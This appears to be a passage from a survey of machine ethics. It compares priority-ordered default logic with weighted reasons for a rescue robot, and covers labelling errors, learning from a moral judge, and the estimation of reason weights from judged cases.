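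*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that uses GenEth but still needs labels. The robot starts from ten true-or-false perceptions, such as "low battery" and "refused medication". A decision tree derived from an ethicist's examples uses these to give each of six actions a degree for each of seven duties. When a patient has refused medication after a reminder, warning the patient violates the duty to respect autonomy to degree 1, and notifying an overseer violates it to degree 2. The two actions are otherwise equal, so the robot chooses the warning. The robot therefore assigns degrees to its actions but records facts about the patient only as true or false.

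Alcaraz and colleagues object that GenEth treats all considerations as the same type and usually allows only five degrees. Their own method also needs someone, perhaps a professional ethicist, to say which facts bear on which actions. Much of the method's accuracy seems to depend on this input. When every consideration had the same weight, their program still found the right answer in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula, compared with more than 90% with learned weights. The cases were computer-generated and the program had their structure exactly right, which nobody can count on in practice.

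### When the labels are wrong

A false label can make a robot with good rules cause serious harm. Suppose the robot has learned to put rescue first and is about to step onto the bridge. Someone is crossing, and a log is floating on the far side. The correct label set is {B}, so only δ1 fires and the robot lets the person cross.

Now suppose its camera mistakes the log for a person:

1. The label set becomes {B, D}, and both rules fire.
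2. The way to the log leads over the bridge, so no move fits both duties.
3. δ2 has priority, so the robot sets φ_C aside.
4. The robot steps onto the bridge and pushes a real person into the river to rescue a log.

Every step after the first works as the designer intended. Someone who inspected only the rules would find nothing wrong, and the robot's explanation would be that a person was drowning. To find the error, an inspector would have to compare the recorded labels with the camera images.

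If the bridge had been empty, the same mistake would have caused only a detour. The log example shows that setting the detector to report a person whenever it is in doubt is not always the cautious choice, even though a missed swimmer may die.

A judge who sees only the robot's behavior can mistake a missing label for a missing rule, and correcting the rules can then do harm. Suppose the robot has both rules but no priority between them. One person is on the bridge and another is drowning within reach of the northern shore, so the robot could respect both duties. Its camera misses the swimmer, so the label set is {B} and the robot carries on with its delivery. The judge objects that it should have rescued the drowning person. The procedure of Baum and colleagues moves the rule the judge cites above every rule the robot was following, so the rule to rescue people (δ2) now outranks the rule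 against pushing them (δ1). The judge may think that pushing people is never acceptable, and nothing in the feedback implied otherwise. But the next time the robot detects someone drowning and a person on the bridge blocks its way, it will push that person.

Logic can catch some perception errors. Liao and colleagues consider a care robot that perceives its battery as both low and fully charged. They add rules stating that a low battery is not fully charged, and that a fully charged battery is not low unless something is wrong with it. Given the further fact that the battery is faulty, the robot keeps "low battery" and rejects "fully charged". A similar rule could rule out a person being on the bridge and in the water at once. But this kind of check only finds contradictions, so it would not catch a robot mistaking a log for a swimmer.

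Labels that are too coarse produce contradictory feedback. If the judge demands a rescue in one state and objects to one in another state with the same labels, the judge may be inconsistent or may be responding to a fact that has no label. Baum and colleagues treat inconsistency as a drawback of human judges, and planned to start with an automatic judge to avoid it. GenEth's approach seems better here because it treats a contradiction as a possible sign that the case description is incomplete.

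Facts that come in degrees cause a different problem. Someone standing knee-deep in the river is not drowning and someone sinking below the surface is, but D has to switch from false to true at some threshold in between. The robot ignores the person until that threshold is crossed, then abandons its delivery. A reward-maximising agent's priorities might suddenly flip when, for example, the chance of drowning at each step rises from 0.1 to 0.11, and Dargasz counts it as an advantage of reason-based agents that theirs do not. A threshold in the labelling function can bring back the same kind of jump, though it is easier to find and change than one that results from a sum of rewards.

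### Where the labels come from

None of these perception errors can occur in Dargasz's experiments, because the simulator tracks everyone's position and computes the labels exactly. The automatic judge receives the same labels. The robot learns its rules and its movements, but not how to recognise that someone is drowning. Dargasz notes that an agent must first extract the facts from its environment, and uses the labelled model to supply them directly.

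Dennis and Fisher found that earlier machine ethics prototypes either used very simple methods to establish the morally relevant facts or had an "oracle" supply them. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor for autonomous weapons, generally considered the first implemented system of this kind, assumed that the weapon could identify its targets accurately and received the relevant information as part of each scenario. Dennis and Fisher doubt that any single method can establish all the facts. A simulation can predict whether a robot will hit someone, for example, but not whether it will undermine a patient's autonomy. They propose a separate component for each morally relevant feature, with all of them sending their results to one decision-maker.

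More recent work extracts moral structure from text. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model reads four classic works and looks for dilemmas. For each one, it writes a premise describing the situation and two competing duties as logical formulas. A solver then checks that each duty alone is compatible with the premise but both together are not. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed.

The dilemmas serve as training material for a language model, but a similar method could propose labels and duties for a robot. The solver would be of limited help with the labels, since it checks only whether the formulas are consistent with each other. If the model misread the story, its formulas could still pass. For example, if it mistook a log in the water for a person, "a person is on the bridge and another is drowning" would still be consistent.

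## Combining reasons by a priority order

Suppose someone is drowning and another person on the bridge blocks the robot's way to the drowning person. If δ1 and δ2 are ordinary if-then statements, φ_C and φ_R both follow from the facts, although the robot cannot do both. That is a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including a duty to throw the package into the river.

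Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, avoids this because its rules can have exceptions. In its stock example, someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, because birds normally fly. When they learn that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw the conclusion, because the rule that penguins don't fly has priority over the rule about birds. The philosopher John Horty turned this logic into a theory of reasons. In *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, he treats a reason as the premise of a rule that applies in the situation, and uses the logic of such rules to explain how reasons support conclusions. Baum and colleagues use Horty's logic for the part of the agent that derives its obligations, as does Dargasz.

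### Facts, rules and an order

A default theory has three parts, (W, Δ, <).

W is the set of statements that the robot treats as true. It contains the labels of the current state and, in Dargasz's version, general knowledge. If the robot cannot meet some of its duties together, W also contains a statement that those duties conflict, which the robot works out from its available moves.

Δ is the set of default rules. (Horty's own letter for it is D, which would clash with D for "a person is drowning".)

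The last part, <, is the priority order, where δ1 < δ2 means that δ2 ranks higher. No rule outranks itself, and if δ3 outranks δ2 and δ2 outranks δ1, then δ3 outranks δ1. Some pairs of rules may be unranked.

Δ and < together make up the robot's reason theory. They change only when the moral judge corrects them, whereas W changes with the state.

Nair and Horty list several sources for a ranking. One is specificity, as when a rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds. Others are reliability, as when a meteorologist and a passer-by disagree about the weather, and authority, as when a colonel's orders override a major's. None of these ranks δ1 and δ2 in the bridge example. Being on a bridge is not a special case of drowning or the reverse, and nobody has issued any orders. Ranking them requires a moral judgement, which the agents learn from their judge.

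### When a rule binds

A scenario, Γ, is any set of rules taken from Δ. The robot could accept none of the rules, some of them or all of them, and the task is to find the sets that make sense. Prem(δ) is the premise of a rule δ, Conc(δ) is its conclusion, Conc(Γ) is the set of conclusions of all the rules in Γ, and ⊢ means "logically implies". Horty defines four properties that a rule can have relative to a scenario.

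| A rule δ is | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| triggered | its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions already accepted | W ∪ Conc(Γ) ⊢ Prem(δ) |
| conflicted | the facts and the conclusions already accepted rule out its conclusion | W ∪ Conc(Γ) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
| defeated | a triggered rule δ′ ranks higher, and the conclusion of δ′, given the facts, rules out that of δ | δ < δ′ and W ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ) |
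| binding | it is triggered, not conflicted and not defeated | δ ∈ Binding(Γ) |

A scenario is proper if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it:

Γ = Binding(Γ).

A set that fails this test either leaves out a rule that binds or includes one that doesn't.

This definition, which Baum and colleagues and Dargasz both use, is slightly too broad in general. If the only rule is A → A and there are no facts, accepting the rule gives the robot A, which triggers the rule. The set containing that rule therefore passes the test, although nothing supports A. Horty calls sets that pass "stable" and requires proper scenarios to be grounded in the facts as well. For some other theories, no set passes. An example is a theory with the rules "accept A" and "if A, then not A", where the second rule ranks higher.

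Neither problem can arise in the bridge example, because the rules' premises are facts, their conclusions are duties, and no duty implies a fact. Which rules are triggered therefore depends only on W. The proper scenarios are the largest sets of undefeated triggered rules whose duties the robot can meet together, and at least one exists whenever W is consistent.

### The dilemma worked through

In the dilemma, W = {B, D, ¬(φ_C ∧ φ_R)} and Δ = {δ1, δ2}. Both rules are triggered in every scenario because B and D are in W. The two rules have four subsets, and the table lists the binding rules for each, first with no ranking and then with rescue ranked higher.

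| Γ | Conflicted | Binding, no order | Binding, δ1 < δ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none | δ1 and δ2 | δ2 |
| {δ1} | δ2 | δ1 (proper) | none |
| {δ2} | δ1 | δ2 (proper) | δ2 (proper) |
| {δ1, δ2} | δ1 and δ2 | none | none |

Without a priority order, both rules are binding if the robot accepts neither, because nothing conflicts with them. The empty set omits them, so it is not proper. If the robot accepts only δ1, then φ_C, together with the statement that the robot cannot do both, implies ¬φ_R. δ2 is therefore conflicted and δ1 is the only binding rule, so {δ1} is proper. By the same reasoning, {δ2} is proper. If the robot accepts both rules, each duty rules out the other and neither rule is binding, so {δ1, δ2} is not proper.

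If rescue is now ranked higher, δ1 is defeated in every scenario, because δ2 is triggered, it outranks δ1, and φ_R together with W implies ¬φ_C. {δ1} fails because its only member is no longer binding, and the empty set fails because it leaves out δ2. Accepting both rules still produces a contradiction. Only {δ2} remains, so the robot ought to rescue. A judge who sided with Ross would rank δ1 higher, and the same steps would leave only {δ1}.

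If the robot can reach the drowning person from the northern shore, W is just {B, D}. Nothing then implies ¬φ_C or ¬φ_R, so neither rule is conflicted or defeated. Both rules are binding in all four subsets of {δ1, δ2}, so {δ1, δ2} is the only proper scenario. Ranking δ2 above δ1 does not change this, because a higher rule defeats a lower one only if their conclusions conflict.

Horty's slides leave W out of the definition of defeat. This makes no difference in the Tweety example, since "flies" and "doesn't fly" contradict each other without further information. But φ_R implies ¬φ_C only given the layout of the scene, so without W, δ1 would never be defeated and {δ1} would stay proper however high rescue ranked. The agents therefore need the definition that includes W, which is the one they use.

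The order also must not contain loops. If it contained both δ1 < δ2 and δ2 < δ1, each rule would defeat the other in the dilemma. The empty set would then be the only proper scenario, so the robot would have no duty to either person and would continue its delivery. Contradictory corrections from a judge could produce such a loop.

A defeated rule can still defeat a lower one, because a defeater only has to be triggered. Suppose a lower rule, δ0, requires the robot to cross at once when someone on the far shore needs the medicine it is carrying. Crossing conflicts with φ_C but not with rescuing a swimmer on the far side. With δ0 < δ1 < δ2, the rescue rule δ2 defeats δ1, the rule against pushing, but δ1 still defeats δ0. The robot then crosses the bridge to reach the swimmer but has no duty to bring the medicine, even though the only duty that conflicted with δ0 was itself defeated. That seems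 wrong, and a designer who adds a third rule should check for it.

### When more than one scenario survives

Without a ranking, the dilemma has two proper scenarios, {δ1} and {δ2}. Each generates an extension, which contains everything that follows from W and the scenario's conclusions. One extension contains φ_C and the other φ_R, so the theory does not yet determine what the robot ought to do. In *Reasons as Defaults*, Horty (2012) develops two ways of deriving obligations from the extensions.

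- On the conflict account, the robot ought to do Y if Y is in some extension. It ought not to push, and it ought to rescue, though it can't do both.
- On the disjunctive account, the robot ought to do Y if Y is in every extension. Neither φ_C nor φ_R is, but "φ_C or φ_R" is, so the robot ought to do one or the other.

Dargasz and Baum and colleagues swap these definitions, giving "each extension" for the conflict account and "any extension" for the disjunctive one. The mistake does not affect the agents. Baum and colleagues say they adopt the disjunctive account, and the obligation they derive is a disjunction, which fits the correct definition, "every extension".

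On the conflict account, the robot fails to do something it ought to do, whichever action it chooses. On the disjunctive account, it does all that it ought to, whether it waits or rescues. The disjunctive account suits the aim of requiring only that actions be justified, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the person left in the water had a claim the robot failed to meet.

The conflict account has a drawback of its own. Two inferences about oughts seem harmless. The first is that if you ought to do X, and X entails Y, you ought to do Y. The second is that if you ought to do X and ought to do Y, and the two are consistent, you ought to do both. Nair and Horty show that once oughts can conflict, these inferences together lead to absurdity. In the bridge example, one extension contains φ_R and the other ¬φ_R. If the robot ought to rescue, it ought to rescue or throw the package away.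 It also ought not to rescue. Together, these imply that it ought to throw the package away. Horty's conflict account avoids this result by never combining oughts from different extensions, which means rejecting the second inference.

Both accounts, taken literally, also imply that someone ought to be drowning, because D is in every extension. The agents avoid this by taking their duties only from the conclusions of the rules in a scenario.

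The robot has to settle on one scenario before it can act, and both designs have it choose at random. Dargasz compares a robot that does not choose to Buridan's ass, which starves because it cannot choose between two equally tempting piles of hay. Horty (2002) had already called an arbitrary choice a sensible policy, though it does not define what follows from a theory, since the conclusions depend on which scenario is picked.

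In both algorithms the robot draws again at every step, which can make one outcome much more likely than the other even when each draw is even. Suppose the robot stands next to a person who will be on the bridge for four more steps. It waits if it draws {δ1}, and steps forward and pushes the person if it draws {δ2}. If the two are equally likely, the chance that it waits all four times is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%, so it pushes the person about 94% of the time. A judge who prefers waiting would have nothing to object to until the push had happened. Drawing once and keeping the result until the conflict ends would reduce the chance of a push to one half.

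It is also unclear that a coin toss should settle every conflict between unranked reasons. Nair and Horty give the example of someone who has accidentally promised a private dinner on the same evening to each of two identical twins. The two reasons are equally strong, and tossing a coin seems fine. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student torn between joining the Free French and caring for his mother. Those reasons seem impossible to compare, and a coin toss seems much less appropriate. A partial order treats the two cases alike. A robot that is still learning may also face a pair in which one reason is stronger but nobody has taught it which. Asking someone, if there is time, then seems better than tossing a coin.

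### Letting reasons settle the ranking

The agents use a fixed order, so δ2 outranks δ1 either in every state or in none. Dargasz mentions that Horty also has a version with variable priorities, in which the robot reasons about the ranking as it reasons about anything else. In that version, the statement that δ1 ranks below δ2, written δ1 ≺ δ2, can appear in W or as the conclusion of a default rule. W also gains two axioms. The first is that if δ ranks below δ′, then δ′ does not rank below δ. The second is that if δ ranks below δ′ and δ′ ranks below δ″, then δ ranks below δ″.

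Each scenario now brings its own order with it:

δ <_Γ δ′ exactly when W ∪ Conc(Γ) ⊢ (δ ≺ δ′).

Γ is proper if it passes the earlier test using the order it generates. To check this, one takes a candidate set, derives its order, and tests whether exactly its members are binding under that order.

The life jacket shows how this works. Let J be the fact that the person in the water is wearing one, and add two rules about the ranking:

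- δ3 = ⊤ → (δ1 ≺ δ2), where ⊤ is always true. Rescue normally comes first.
- δ4 = J → (δ2 ≺ δ1). If the swimmer has a life jacket, not pushing comes first.

W also contains δ3 ≺ δ4, so the special case overrides the normal one. Suppose B, D and J all hold and the robot cannot meet both duties. The candidate {δ2, δ3} fails because δ4 is triggered, outranks δ3 and contradicts it, so δ3 is not binding. The candidate {δ1, δ4} generates δ2 ≺ δ1. Under that order, δ1 defeats δ2 and δ4 defeats δ3, which leaves exactly δ1 and δ4. {δ1, δ4} is the only proper scenario, so the robot lets the person cross first. Without the life jacket, δ4 is not triggered and {δ2, δ3} is the only proper scenario, so the robot rescues at once.

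If the bridge is empty, the robot still rescues the swimmer in the life jacket, because the lower rank matters only when duties conflict. A ranking can therefore serve some of the purposes of numerical weights, but it sets a duty's importance only relative to particular rules. δ4 ranks rescue below not pushing and doesn't specify how rescue compares with any other duty.

Some facts should remove a reason altogether. If the person in the water is taking part in a rescue drill, the robot has no reason to pull them out, and no reason to leave them there either. Horty writes Out(δ2) to mean that the rule δ2 is excluded, and changes the definition of triggering so that excluded rules cannot be triggered. Exclusion differs from a very low rank, although Horty once thought they were the same. Suppose a captain orders you to do something, a major orders you not to, and a colonel tells you to ignore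 the major. If exclusion meant ranking below some cut-off, the captain's order would be excluded too, because it ranks below the major's, but it seems to stand.

Horty's logic therefore meets the objection that rankings should change with context. The agents as built can meet it more clumsily if a designer gives swimmers with and without life jackets separate labels and rules, and ranks one rule above δ1 and the other below it. This gives the same verdicts in the life-jacket case, but the labels multiply with every further circumstance that affects the ranking. To learn δ4 itself, the robot would need corrections that contain more information. "You should have let him cross, because he was on the bridge" leaves out that the life jacket was why crossing came first.

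### Several weaker reasons against a stronger one

Nair and Horty themselves raise a harder objection, that reasons can add up. Max is invited to a distant relative's wedding at an inconvenient time. He would not go just to see his aunt Olive, nor just to see his aunt Petunia, but seeing both would make the trip worthwhile. In a priority order, the inconvenience outranks the reason to see each aunt, so it defeats both reasons and Max stays at home.

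In the bridge case, suppose a judge has ranked not pushing above rescue because saving one person does not justify pushing another into the river. If five people are drowning, D is true just as it was for one, so the robot still waits. Giving each swimmer a separate label and rule would not help, because δ1 outranks all five rules and defeats them one at a time. The robot would wait even if five hundred people were drowning. Some people think it should, since they hold that pushing is wrong however many it would save, but the robot would wait whether or not its judge agreed with them. Even a trivial reason would defeat any number of reasons ranked below it.

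The best reply is to treat the combination as a further reason with its own rank. Max has a reason to see Olive, a reason to see Petunia, and a reason to see them both, and the last outranks the inconvenience. For the robot, this means adding the rule "if at least five people are drowning, rescue" and ranking it above δ1. The new rule defeats δ1, and rescue becomes obligatory. If the swimmers have separate labels, the robot can use general knowledge to infer that at least five people are drowning, so it needs no new sensor.

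Using a separate rule for a combination of reasons has one advantage over adding the reasons up, because reasons that individually favor the same action can together favor a different one. In an example from Nair and Horty, one symptom suggests a disease that drug A treats, and another symptom suggests a different disease that drug A also treats. The two symptoms together suggest a third disease, for which drug A is wrong. Adding the reasons would make the case for drug A look twice as strong, while a separate rule for the combination gives the right answer.

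The difficulty with this reply is explaining how a combination gets its rank. Nair and Horty find it implausible that the reason to see both aunts has nothing to do with the reasons to see each. If its rank does derive from theirs, that derivation needs an explanation, and in 2014 they knew of no successful one. Without it, a judge has to teach each combination separately. The reply is still good enough for a handful of facts, because most combinations will never matter and a threshold such as "at least five" covers many at once. It also produces a list of rules that anyone can read. It works badly where reasons come in amounts, because a robot that has learned what to do about five swimmers has learned nothing about four, or about four swimmers and a dog.

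## Combining reasons by weight

With numerical weights, the robot can solve the problem of the five swimmers by addition. Suppose the person on the bridge is a reason of weight 8 against pushing through, and each drowning person is a reason of weight 3 in favour. One or two swimmers do not justify the push, but three do, because their combined weight is 9. Nobody has to teach the robot about each combination, such as three swimmers or two swimmers and a dog, but it does need a separate label for each swimmer.

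On the weighing model, every reason has a direction, for or against an action, and a weight. An action is required if the reasons for it outweigh the reasons against it, forbidden if they weigh less, and optional if the two sides weigh the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard principle for more than two options as a tournament, in which an action is permissible if it loses to no alternative in a pairwise comparison.

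### The piece of cake

To make this picture computable, Alcaraz and colleagues write each reason as a tuple, (p, c, w, r⁺) or (p, c, w, r⁻), where p is a fact, c is the action it bears on, and w is a weight of at least 0. The symbol r⁺ means that p counts for c, and r⁻ means that it counts against c.

In their example, your mother gave you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. You are now on a video call with her, and your hungry niece is sitting next to you. You can eat the cake or give it to your niece. The promise becomes the reason (Promise, EatCake, 2, r⁺), and there are four other reasons.

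| Fact | Counts | Default weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | for eating | 2 | 0 |
| You would enjoy it | for eating | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | for giving | 3 | 3 |
| Your niece would enjoy it | for giving | 2 | 2 |
| Your niece stole a toy today | against giving | 3 | 1 |
| Balance for eating | | 4 | 2 |
| Balance for giving | | 2 | 4 |

A reason's default weight is its weight before anything else in the situation affects it. At default weights, eating the cake wins by 4 to 2, so it is required.

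The example then adds that your niece sincerely regrets the theft, and that your mother notices her hungry look and releases you from the promise. These facts change the weight of other reasons instead of counting for or against an action. An attenuator reduces a reason's weight, an amplifier increases it, and an undercutter removes it. The regret is an attenuator with weight 2, and the release is an undercutter with weight 3. Their tuples have the same shape as before, except that c is a reason instead of an action.

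The simplest of the four formulas for a final weight is

final weight = u × max(0, default weight + amplifiers − attenuators),

where u is 0 if an undercutter of positive weight applies and 1 otherwise. The theft falls to 3 − 2 = 1 and the promise to 0. Giving the cake away now wins by 4 to 2. Either modifier alone would only produce a tie, at 4 to 4 with the regret and 2 to 2 with the release, and you could do as you liked.

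Modifiers can have their own modifiers. If somebody had bullied your mother into releasing you from the promise, that fact could undercut the release, and the promise would regain its weight. The modifiers, reasons and actions therefore form a graph, with arrows from modifiers to reasons or other modifiers, and from reasons to actions. The program starts with the items that nothing modifies and works toward the actions. This kind of graph comes from formal argumentation, the study of how arguments attack and support each other. *Reasons in Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Streit, de Wit and Knoks, 2023) had already used such a model to replace the metaphor of scales.

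The other three formulas multiply and divide. They also reduce the theft's weight to 1, because 3 / (1 + 2) = 1, but in other cases their results differ from the additive formula's. An amplifier of 2 raises a weight of 3 to 5 under the additive formula and to 9 under the others. An attenuator of 4 cancels the same reason under the additive formula, as an undercutter would, but leaves it with a weight of 0.6 under the others.

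A designer also has to avoid entering a reason twice. When there are only two options, a reason against one is a reason for the other, much as "Joe is taller than Jack" and "Jack is shorter than Joe" describe the same relation. If the designer entered the promise both as a reason for eating and as a reason against giving, it would count double.

### Permissible but not required

If each reason has a single weight, an action is optional only when the reasons tie exactly, and any small change in weight breaks the tie. But optional actions seem to stay optional after small changes. If you may refuse to run into a burning building to save a child, you may presumably still refuse when the child is holding a small dog.

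If litter on the path gives the delivery robot a moral reason of weight 0.1 to pick it up, nothing weighs against that reason, because the robot's delivery is not a moral reason. The robot would have to stop for every piece of litter it passed.

One solution, which goes back to the philosopher Josh Gert, is to give each reason two weights. Its justifying weight measures how good it is at making an action permissible, and its requiring weight measures how good it is at making the alternatives impermissible. An action is permissible if the justifying weight of the reasons for it is at least as large as the requiring weight of the reasons for each alternative. Suppose the delivery has a justifying weight of 5 and a requiring weight of 0, while litter has 0.1 of each and a drowning person 100 of each. The robot may now stop for the litter or pass it, but it must stop for the drowning person.

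*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalises a theory of this kind by the philosopher Chris Tucker and applies it to a case from Frances Kamm. You have promised to meet a friend at a café, and on the way you see a child in a burning building. You can keep the promise, save the child and suffer severe burns, or stand and watch. With single weights of 100 for saving the child's life, 500 for avoiding the burns and 25 for keeping the promise, saving the child scores −400 and going to the café scores 25, so you are forbidden to save the child. If each reason instead has two weights, avoiding the burns can have a justifying weight of 500 and a requiring weight of 0. You may then save the child or go to the café, but you may not stand and watch, because watching has no advantage over going to the café.

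Alcaraz and colleagues use a single weight. One of them, Streit, takes up the two roles in a doctoral thesis, *From Metaethics to Machine Decisions* (2024), and uses a defeasible logic to resolve paradoxes about acts that go beyond duty. The thesis's learning agent is based on a different model.

### Do weights simply add up?

According to the Encyclopedia, philosophers universally reject the view that weights always add up. Heat is a reason not to go running, and so is rain, but together they can be a weaker reason than either alone because rain makes the heat easier to bear. A common reply is that heat and rain matter only because they make a run miserable, and that one should add up only the fundamental reasons, in this case the misery. But fundamental reasons can overlap. If shooting Vic would cause severe pain, then "it would cause pain" and "it would cause severe pain" are both reasons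 not to do it, and adding their weights counts some of the pain twice. *A Holist Balance Scale* (Tucker 2022) compares this to weighing a phone and then adding the weight of its processor. A robot with separate labels for "a person is in the water" and "a person is drowning" could easily make the same mistake.

Tucker's own example is harder to explain by adding weights. A benefit to Bert weighs 10 when only Bert can benefit, and a benefit to Ernie weighs 10 when only Ernie can, but when both can benefit the total is 18. The benefits do not overlap, and neither derives from the other. Tucker answers that each benefit attenuates the other, lowering its weight to 9, so the weights still add up to 18. This saves addition, but if one may always choose attenuations that produce the right total, it is hard to see what could count as evidence against adding.

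Whether the repair works also depends on the formula. Under the additive formula, two attenuators of weight 1 give the right total of 18 for Bert and Ernie. With n people, each benefit weighs 10 − (n − 1), so the total is n(11 − n). This is 30 for five people but 0 for eleven, so a robot using this formula would give no weight to saving eleven drowning people. Two of the other formulas avoid this problem. With attenuators of weight 1/9, they give a total of 90n/(n + 8), which is also 18 for two people but keeps rising as more are added.

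### Does a reason weigh the same everywhere?

Atomists hold that a fact that is a reason in one situation is a reason of the same weight in every other. Holists hold that context can change the fact's weight, reverse its direction or stop it from being a reason at all. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, a holist, points out that a promise made under coercion may be no reason to do what you promised. Someone's need for help may also be a stronger reason to help them when nobody else is around.

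An atomist can answer that Dancy describes the reasons too coarsely, and that the real reason was "I promised freely." Tucker's preferred case for holism is harder to redescribe. You can save either your wife or two strangers, and it seems permissible to save your wife. Your marriage might be a second reason, weighed alongside her wellbeing, or it might amplify the reason her wellbeing already gives you. Tucker finds the first account comical because it implies that you would be saving her partly to save the marriage. This argument is persuasive about a husband's motives, but a program could reach the same verdict using either account.

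For a builder, the more important difference is how many numbers the program has to learn. Suppose five circumstances can each affect one reason. A holist needs six weights, one default and five modifiers. An atomist who treats every combination of circumstances as a separate reason needs 2⁵ = 32. But the holist needs fewer weights only if modifiers combine in a regular way. Particularists, the most extreme holists, think no finite set of principles captures how context affects reasons. If they are right, any finite graph will get some cases wrong.

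Alcaraz and colleagues adopt a moderate holism, on which every reason has a fixed default weight that only modifiers can change. Because weights never fall below 0, a modifier cannot turn a reason for an action into a reason against it. If somebody's pleasure normally counts in favor of an action, but this person enjoys humiliating others, the designer has to undercut the usual reason and add a new reason against the action.

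### Estimating weights from verdicts

The weights in the cake example are stipulated, but a working system has to get them from somewhere. Alcaraz and colleagues estimate them from cases in which the right answer is already known. Each training case shows which considerations are present and which actions are permissible, but not the weights. The program also receives the structure of the graph. It then searches for suitable weights with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection:

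1. A candidate solution, or chromosome, is a list with one weight for each consideration, so the cake case needs seven. The program creates ten chromosomes and sets every weight to 2.5, halfway between the limits of 0 and 5.
2. It gives each chromosome a fitness score, which is the number of training cases where those weights produce exactly the right set of permissible actions.
3. It keeps the fitter chromosomes and replaces 40% of the population with children. To produce two children, it cuts two parents at the same point and swaps the ends.
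4. It changes one randomly chosen weight in each child to a random value between 0 and 5.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until a chromosome gets every case right or the generations run out. The experiments allowed 100.

Five verdicts about the cake show why swapping helps. The last three columns show what different weights imply under the additive formula. Every weight is 2.5 unless stated otherwise.

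| Case | Right answer | All at 2.5 | Hunger at 3 | Hunger and theft at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither modifier | eat | eat | eat | eat |
| Regret only | either | either | give | either |
| Release only | either | either | give | either |
| Both modifiers | give | give | give | give |
| No theft, promise still in force | give | either | give | give |
| Fitness | | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Raising the weight of hunger corrects the last case but gets two others wrong, so fitness falls. Raising only the weight of the theft lowers fitness even more, to 2. But if one parent has the higher weight for hunger and another has the higher weight for theft, a child can inherit both and get all five cases right. The two weights must rise by exactly the same amount to preserve the ties.

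### How well the estimates predict

The experiments used synthetic data rather than human judgements. A program generated a large random graph with five possible actions and drew 500 smaller cases from it. It worked out the right answers from the true weights, then hid the weights. The genetic algorithm trained on 200 of the cases and was tested on the other 300.

The estimated weights gave the right answer in roughly 90% of test cases with 50 considerations and well above 80% with 100. Picking one of the five actions at random would be right at most about a fifth of the time.

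The choice of formula made little difference. Average accuracy stayed between 90.3% and 95.7% whichever formula produced the right answers and whichever the learner used, and the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Alcaraz and colleagues welcome this result because any one formula can look arbitrary. But they tested random graphs, and the example of the eleven swimmers shows that the choice can matter a great deal in a particular case.

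They also replaced some of the training answers with random ones. Accuracy barely changed as the errors increased, though they had expected it to collapse. With 40% of the answers at risk of replacement, it was 90.6% for the additive formula and 94.7% for one of the others. This is probably because random errors don't consistently favor any one set of wrong weights, so the true weights still fit more cases than any other set. But human errors are often not random. If every judge cares too little about drowning dogs, the program will learn to give them too little weight.

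Learning the weights adds 22 to 28 percentage points over giving every consideration the same weight, somewhat less than the 30 to 40 that Alcaraz and colleagues mention. They say the method is not ready for real use. Streit takes the work further in the thesis, first using a holist weighing model to answer philosophical objections to weighing, then building a learning agent on that model and testing its accuracy and robustness.

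### Different weights, same verdicts

The weights that solve the five cake cases are 2.5 wherever Alcaraz and colleagues stipulated 2, and stay at 3 for hunger and theft. (The release only needs a weight above 0.) Both sets of weights give the same verdicts in the five cases and in every other case made by adding or removing these seven facts, so further verdicts about the same facts could not show which set is right.

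The original and learned weights can give different verdicts once a case goes beyond those facts. Suppose the choice is between pleasure for three people and food for two hungry ones. With the original weights, the options tie at 6, but with the learned weights, pleasure wins by 7.5 to 6. The accuracy figures do not settle such cases because they measure how often the verdicts match, not how close the weights are.

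The philosopher Dalia Drai objects that a holist has no principled way to assign default weights. Tucker replies that one can infer the weights from which acts are permissible, as scientists infer a theory from observations. The comparison seems fair, but when two theories fit the data, scientists look for an observation that separates them. Someone training a robot should likewise ask the judge about three people's pleasure and two people's hunger. Until then, the robot's reported weight of 3 for hunger is one of many that fit the data.

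### Learning principles instead

GenEth, the program that builds its list of features with ethicists, also learns from judged cases, but it produces a principle instead of weights. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. The rules specify how much better one action must be than another on particular duties to be preferred.

A single principle can fit both of the earlier driving cases, the hospital trip and the driver who speeds for no apparent reason: "prefer an action if it is better by at least 1 for preventing harm, or by at least 3 for keeping to the speed limit". On the way to hospital, leaving the driver in control is better by 2 for preventing harm, and taking control is better by only 2 for keeping to the speed limit, so the driver stays in control. In the other case, taking control is better by 4 for keeping to the speed limit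 and the two actions are equal for preventing harm, so the car takes over.

A person can read such a principle and argue with it, and Alcaraz and colleagues accept that their method produces nothing comparable. Their method can learn from contradictory cases, however, whereas someone has to remove the contradictions before GenEth can learn. But a contradiction can be a sign of a missing fact, and the genetic algorithm gets one of the two verdicts wrong without flagging the contradiction. A designer could get the benefits of both methods by checking the cases for contradictions before estimating the weights.

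### What a reinforcement learner would need

Alcaraz and colleagues' program learns from judged cases rather than reward, and it never acts in an environment. To use it on the bridge, a builder would first have to link each state in the graph to labels for the reasons and modifiers present in that state.

The next problem is that the cases offer complete actions, such as giving the cake away, while a reinforcement learner chooses one move at a time. Philosophers discuss a similar problem using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and write the review, but who will never write it if he accepts. Looking at "accept" on its own is misleading, and so is looking at the robot's step toward the water on its own, because the value of each depends on what follows. One proposal, maximalism, is to weigh only fully specified options and work out the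 status of their parts from the result. The builder would then weigh "let the person cross, then rescue" against "push through and rescue", and convert the chosen option into moves.

The verdict then has to influence behaviour. It could replace the priority order in an agent like Dargasz's, where it would determine the robot's duties and the robot would use the task reward to choose among the permissible actions. Alternatively, the builder could use the balance of reasons as a moral reward, kept separate from the task reward as Knoks and Slavkovik recommend.

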